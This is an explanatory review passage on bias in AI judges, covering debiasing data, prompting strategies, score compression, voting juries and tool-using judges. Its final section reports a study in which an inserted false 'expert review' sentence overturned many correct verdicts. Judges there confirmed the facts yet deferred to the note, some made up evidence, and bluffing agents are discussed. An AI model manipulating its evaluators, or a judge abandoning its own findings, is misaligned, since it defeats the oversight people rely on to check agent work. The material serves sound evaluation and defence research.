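Zhou and colleagues tried to remove biases from judges as well as measure them. They took ordinary preference data, in which each question has a better and a worse answer, and had GPT-4o write extra bad answers. Each contained a subtle mistake and a feature that judges are known to favour, such as assertive wording. GPT-4o then checked that the original good answer was still better, and the team dropped the 11.9% of cases that failed this check.

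They used this data to train two judges from the small model Qwen2.5-7B, one that reasons before choosing an answer and one that is a reward model. The table compares them with judges trained without the extra bad answers. JudgeBench is a separate set of hard comparisons. The fourth column shows the bias sensitivity rate, which is the share of correct verdicts that become wrong after the rewrite.

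| Judge | Accuracy, original pairs | Accuracy, rewritten pairs | Bias sensitivity rate | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning judge, untrained | 71.8% | 61.4% | 26.9% | 37.1% |
| Reasoning judge, ordinary data | 73.1% | 64.9% | 20.7% | 53.4% |
| Reasoning judge, with extra bad answers | 72.1% | 77.4% | 10.8% | 49.7% |
| Reward model, ordinary data | 77.0% | 56.9% | 33.3% | 60.9% |
| Reward model, with extra bad answers | 75.9% | 77.7% | 14.4% | 63.1% |

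The extra data roughly halved the rate in both kinds of judge. With it, the reasoning judge scored nearly 4 points lower on JudgeBench and between 1 and 3 points lower on three other general tests than with ordinary training. A second reward model, trained to compare the good answer with all the bad ones at once, lowered the rate to 12.2% but scored lower on JudgeBench, at 58.3%.

The trained judges may have learned to treat the stylistic feature as a sign of a bad answer instead of ignoring it. A judge that ignored it would do about equally well on the original and rewritten pairs. In the table, the trained judges do better on the rewritten pairs, by 5 points for the reasoning judge, while the untrained judge does 10 points worse on them. The trained judges could have learned this from the added training data, where the feature always belonged to a bad answer, and the test pairs follow the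 same pattern.

If so, training a model on their verdicts would push it to avoid sounding sure even when it was right, like the speakers that LACIE's listener rejected for hedging too much. Putting the cue on the better answer would show whether this has happened. The figures also pool twelve biases for the reasoning judge and nine for the reward model, so the effect on assertive wording alone could be larger or smaller.

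### Better prompts and noisier scores

Most teams can't retrain their judge, so Soumik compared nine strategies that change only the prompt or the number of calls. The best one asks the judge to reason step by step and score the answers against a rubric, then repeats the request with the order of the answers reversed. If the two verdicts differ, the result is a tie. The table shows how often each judge agreed with the reference labels on two benchmarks, MT-Bench and LLMBar. In MT-Bench, people compared ordinary chatbot answers. In LLMBar, one answer is clearly better and the worse one is superficially attractive.

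| Judge | MT-Bench, basic prompt | MT-Bench, combined strategy | LLMBar, basic prompt | LLMBar, combined strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 65.5% | 83.5% | 76.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% | 69.5% | 74.0% | 78.0% |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 65.7% | 73.4% | 65.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0% | 69.5% | 66.5% | 53.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% | 71.0% | 80.0% | 81.0% |

The strategy helped three judges on MT-Bench and hurt three on LLMBar. The tie rule probably explains much of the harm. About a quarter of the MT-Bench labels are ties, so calling a tie there is often right, but calling one on LLMBar is always a mistake. Reversing the order without the other changes lowered agreement on LLMBar for all five judges, by 1.5 to 11 points. Step-by-step reasoning alone was safer there and raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement from 74% to 87%.

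Higher agreement did not always come with less bias. The combined strategy gave Claude Sonnet 4 its largest gain on MT-Bench, but the model's preference for formatted answers rose slightly, from 0.68 to 0.73 on a scale where 0 means no preference and 1 means always choosing them. Reasoning alone lowered that preference to 0.49. The experiments ran in the spring of 2025 and didn't cover tone, so they provide little evidence of how current judges would respond to confident wording.

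Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar (2026), in *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation*, leave the judge as it is and adjust its scores. They first measure how far the scores move when an answer changes in ways that shouldn't matter, such as its formatting. They then compress the scores towards a central value and add random noise, so that

Pr(change in the adjusted scores > τ) ≤ δ

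Here τ is the largest change the team will tolerate, and δ is the chance that a change exceeds it. With τ = 0.5 and δ = 0.01, the adjusted scores had a correlation of 61% to 99% with the original rankings across four judges.

The guarantee holds only if τ is greater than the typical change multiplied by √(2/δ), which is about 14 when δ is 0.01. The typical change must therefore be below 0.035. If reformatting an answer normally moves its score by a full point, the scores must shrink to less than a twenty-eighth of their original spread. The noise matters much less than this shrinking. Under the team's theorem, any amount of noise up to a small maximum satisfies the bound, and less noise makes the scores more useful.

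This helps someone reading a leaderboard, because the compressed scores no longer make a small, possibly spurious lead look large. It protects someone training a model much less. Compression keeps the scores in the same order, so a judge that ranked a confident mistake above a hesitant right answer will usually still do so, and the high correlations imply that most of the original ranking survived, biases included. The guarantee also covers only the answers and the kinds of change the team tested, which were formatting and the weighting of the rubric.

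### Why more judges help so little

Majority voting is a common way to make judgments more reliable. If a judge is right 60% of the time and its mistakes are independent, a majority of five votes is right 68% of the time. But votes from language models are far from independent. Yang and colleagues measured the correlation between the errors in repeated votes from the same judge, where 0 means independent and 1 means the votes are always right or wrong together. On LLMBar, it was 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax's models and 0.94 to 0.97 for Alibaba's Qwen3 models.

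The formula accounts for correlation between votes by letting the judge's chance of being right vary from question to question. For a judge that is right 60% of the time with a correlation of 0.7, it gives the majority of five votes an accuracy of 60.3%, about a third of a point higher than a single vote. Its predictions were typically within one point of the observed accuracy, compared with 8 or 9 points for predictions that assumed independent votes.

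The smallest judge, Qwen3-1.7B, went from 46.3% with one vote to 48.2% with five. If its votes had been independent, its score would have fallen to about 43%, because it started below 50%. Juries that mixed models from different companies did worse than they would have if their votes had been independent.

Voting is especially bad at correcting a preference for confident wording. It averages out the random errors in judges' verdicts, but judges who share the preference all make the same mistake because they read the same confident answer.

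Having two judges debate changed the results more. Qwen3-1.7B gained 32 points on LLMBar when paired with the much stronger GLM-5.1. But if the program couldn't read a verdict in the first round, it recorded the first answer as the winner, and the team didn't log how often that happened. Some of the gain may come from the second round fixing unreadable verdicts, and some from the weaker judge deferring to the stronger one.

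### Judges that can check the facts

A judge with tools should rely less on wording, because it can run code, query a database or search the web before deciding. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, tested this with judges that inspected the work of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks over many steps. Each judge had a full record of the work and could examine the result. They compared its verdict with and without one added sentence falsely stating that a domain expert had already reviewed the work and reached the opposite conclusion.

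Adding the sentence overturned up to 40% of a judge's correct verdicts, depending on the judge and the task. In one case, an agent had moved 200 rows of data into a new database. The judge confirmed that all 200 had arrived both with and without the sentence, but it scored the work 0.99 without the sentence and 0.70, a failing score, with it.

In a test with Claude Sonnet 4.6, the judge reported more faults as the note's wording became more certain, from "might" through "appears" and "likely" to "definitely". A note that asserted a fault had much more effect than one that asked the judge to check for it. Even a casual remark from someone who admitted to only skimming the work changed about one in ten correct verdicts.

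In 67% to 75% of their harmful changes, the two Claude judges investigated about as thoroughly as before, reached the right conclusion in their own words, and then gave the verdict that the note suggested. They were more likely to give in when they had investigated longer, though the correlation was weak. The open-weight judges showed the opposite pattern, and more of their errors came from stopping early or making up evidence.

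An overconfident agent would probably sway these judges less than the headline figure suggests, which comes from false notes in the judge's prompt. A note had about half the effect when the team placed it in the middle of the agent's record, where an agent's own claims would appear. On four of the five sets of tasks, notes reporting failure also overturned more verdicts than notes reporting success, and an agent that bluffs will claim success.

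Brown and colleagues tried four defences with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The note always contradicted the judge and was therefore sometimes right, so they also counted the wrong verdicts it corrected.

| Defence | Right verdicts overturned | Wrong verdicts corrected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 30% |
| One-line warning that earlier reviews may be unreliable | 5% | 12% |
| Instructions distilled from the judge's past runs | 8% | 13% |
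| Requirement to cite evidence for each criterion | 16% | 19% |
| Second pass that audits failing verdicts | 16% | 29% |

The warning saves 13 of every 100 correct verdicts but loses 18 of every 100 possible corrections. It therefore increases the number of correct verdicts overall only when the judge, on its own, is right more than about 58% of the time (18/31). The team wrote the warning knowing what kind of note to expect, so it may work less well against other cues.

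Verdicts tended to be overturned less often on sets of tasks where the judge could run tests, such as fixing software bugs, though the team did not measure how easy each task was to check. A check that does not use the wording avoids the problem altogether. The microphone measurement that Lobandi and colleagues used as a reward identified the right speaker only about 70% of the time on the training data, but training on it gave almost the same accuracy as training on the true labels. Few questions that people ask a chatbot can be checked with a measurement like that.
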